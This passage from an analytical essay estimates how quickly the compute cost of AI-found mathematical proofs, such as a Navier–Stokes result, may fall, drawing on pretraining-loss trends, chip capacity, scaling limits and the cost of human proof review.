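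| $37,000 (one paper) | 4.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| $300 (one attempt) | 9.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.7 years |

Counting from September 2026, a result of this kind would cost $300 by mid-2029 at the fastest of these rates and by late 2035 at the slowest. The starting cost matters much less than the rate. If the cost falls 10-fold a year, starting from the $15 million that covers all the problems OpenAI tried adds only about four months.

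A change in the rate matters more. If costs fell 40-fold in the first year and 3-fold a year after that, reaching $300 would take 6.7 years instead of 2.7. The $300 target also covers only a successful run, so if one run in ten succeeded on similar problems, each theorem would still cost about $3,000.

Navier–Stokes alone can't show how quickly the cost of a result changes, because that requires the cost of the same result at two dates, and only one is available. Running a 2028 model on the problem would give a second, but the proof has been public since September 2026 and will probably be in that model's training data. Even a model that hadn't seen the proof would benefit if its instructions said which of the official versions of the problem had been solved.

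The original price is uncertain because it comes from a single success. A better test would measure the cost of solving a group of comparable problems with successive models, using only problems that were unsolved when each model's training data ended. Epoch AI's plans for the Erdős list come close to this, but the first official run produced only two successes.

### What the pretraining data imply

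Future declines depend partly on how fast models improve. Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist published in November 2026, records the company's pretraining progress. It gives the log-perplexity of 13 models on unseen text from OpenAI's own code, with lower values meaning better predictions.

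From this record, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would be as hard to predict.)

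The new rate is seven times the old one, but proofs won't necessarily get cheaper seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports similar scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5.2 solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in h1, so most of the mathematical progress between the two models must have come from later training and longer reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example, in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

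The acceleration may also be temporary, since the steep part of the curve covers less than a year. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. If so, progress could slow again once the company has caught up. Mowshowitz also mentions Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, but doubts that it is.

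Other measures don't show the same change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, but attributed it to reasoning models, which came before the break in February. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices show no break where the perplexity data do. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This matters for mathematics, where long attempts are common, but nobody has tested the explanation on open problems.

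Pretraining still matters. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An estimate by Ivanov gives some idea of how much progress would be lost without better pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that capability scores among open models with the same perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

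If pretraining progress stopped and the yearly decline in cost halved on a logarithmic scale, a 10-fold annual decline would become 3.2-fold. The cost of a Navier–Stokes result would then take 8.7 years to fall to $300, instead of 4.3. This is only an illustration, because Ivanov measured capability rather than price and closed models may behave differently.

### How many such runs the chips could support

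Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. The Navier–Stokes group had about 10,000 agents. The table uses invented percentages for a leading laboratory's share of the chips (10%) and the portion of that share it uses for mathematics (1%).

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
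| Agents at once, all chips | 33 million | 171 million |
| Groups of 10,000 at once, all chips | 3,300 | 17,100 |
| Groups at once, one laboratory | 330 | 1,710 |
| Groups at once, 1% of that laboratory's chips | 3 | 17 |
| Runs of 88 hours per year on that 1% | 330 | 1,700 |

The chips could therefore support hundreds of such runs a year without much effect on the laboratory's other work. At a list price of $6.5 million each, the runs would be worth $2.1 billion to $11 billion a year. If customers would otherwise buy that computing time, the laboratory would give up a lot of revenue. The estimate also treats OpenAI's agents as typical, although a stronger model may need more memory per agent.

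With smaller attempts, the laboratory would run out of problems before it ran out of chips. At the low estimate, 1% of its chips could run 33,000 agents at once. If each agent spent three hours on a problem, as in OpenAI's October release, they could make about 96 million attempts a year. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems for that release.

### Whether compute will be enough

The case that further scaling will be enough rests mainly on falling prices and on earlier doubts having proved wrong. Noam Brown of OpenAI told Metz that the Navier–Stokes run was a "very expensive process" but that costs tend to fall as companies improve efficiency. Denain similarly argues in the reply to Ord that users pay for inference every time, but the price of reaching a given capability falls so quickly that the burden may not last. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of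 advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Hilton, an AI researcher, had forecast superhuman mathematical AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s and now thinks that forecast was, if anything, too slow.

These arguments are strongest for problems similar to those that models have already solved. For harder problems, even a large fall in price may help little. Under the exponential estimate of search time, compute that is 22,000 times cheaper adds only 14 steps to the longest proof a prover can find if it has 2 effective choices per step, and about 105 steps if it has 1.1. A better model can lower the number of effective choices, but nobody knows how low it must be for a particular open problem.

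Moalla and colleagues tried h1 on 236 targets listed as open, and it settled eight, or about 3%. Some of the other 228 may need only a larger budget or the next model, while others may have no proof that any foreseeable system could find. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score on settled conjectures from the same collection doesn't show how many of these further scaling would settle.

Progress on optimization problems also gives some reason for doubt. METR's August survey examined seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including chess programs, data compression and the exponent that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size. None had clearly accelerated, although TTT-Discover had reported new records on five optimization problems with little inference compute. People had found every improvement to the matrix exponent, and the six since 2010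 had lowered it by only 0.0024. METR considers several explanations, including that companies spend less on these problems or keep their discoveries secret. The survey covers only public results and predates OpenAI's October release, so it may understate recent progress.

Even if models solve the problems, cheaper tokens don't lower the cost of people's time. At $300 per result, $6.5 million would buy about 22,000 results. If an expert spent 20 hours reading each, as assumed above for the October manuscripts, the reading would take 217 working years and cost about $22 million, or $1,000 per result. Cutting the compute cost from $300 to $3 per result would therefore lower the total by less than a quarter. Better explanations from models could shorten the reading.

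Reading a proof also doesn't teach people everything they would learn from searching for one. Terence Tao compared OpenAI to a wilderness guide who finds a path to a hidden waterfall. Metz quotes him as saying that people then take the same path and "don't spend as much time looking for other paths." Those other paths might have led to different theorems, and the price of the tokens used to find a proof doesn't include that possible loss.

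Extra compute helps least where neither Lean nor an evaluator can pick out the attempt that works. METR notes that numerical measures of discovery generally come from problems that are easy to check, while scientists judge most work by its quality. A thousand proposed definitions or research programs would still need a judge, and building theories may depend more on that judgment than on the number of attempts. Developers could train models to judge such work, but they would need examples of good judgment, and mathematicians sometimes take decades to agree on which ideas were worth pursuing.
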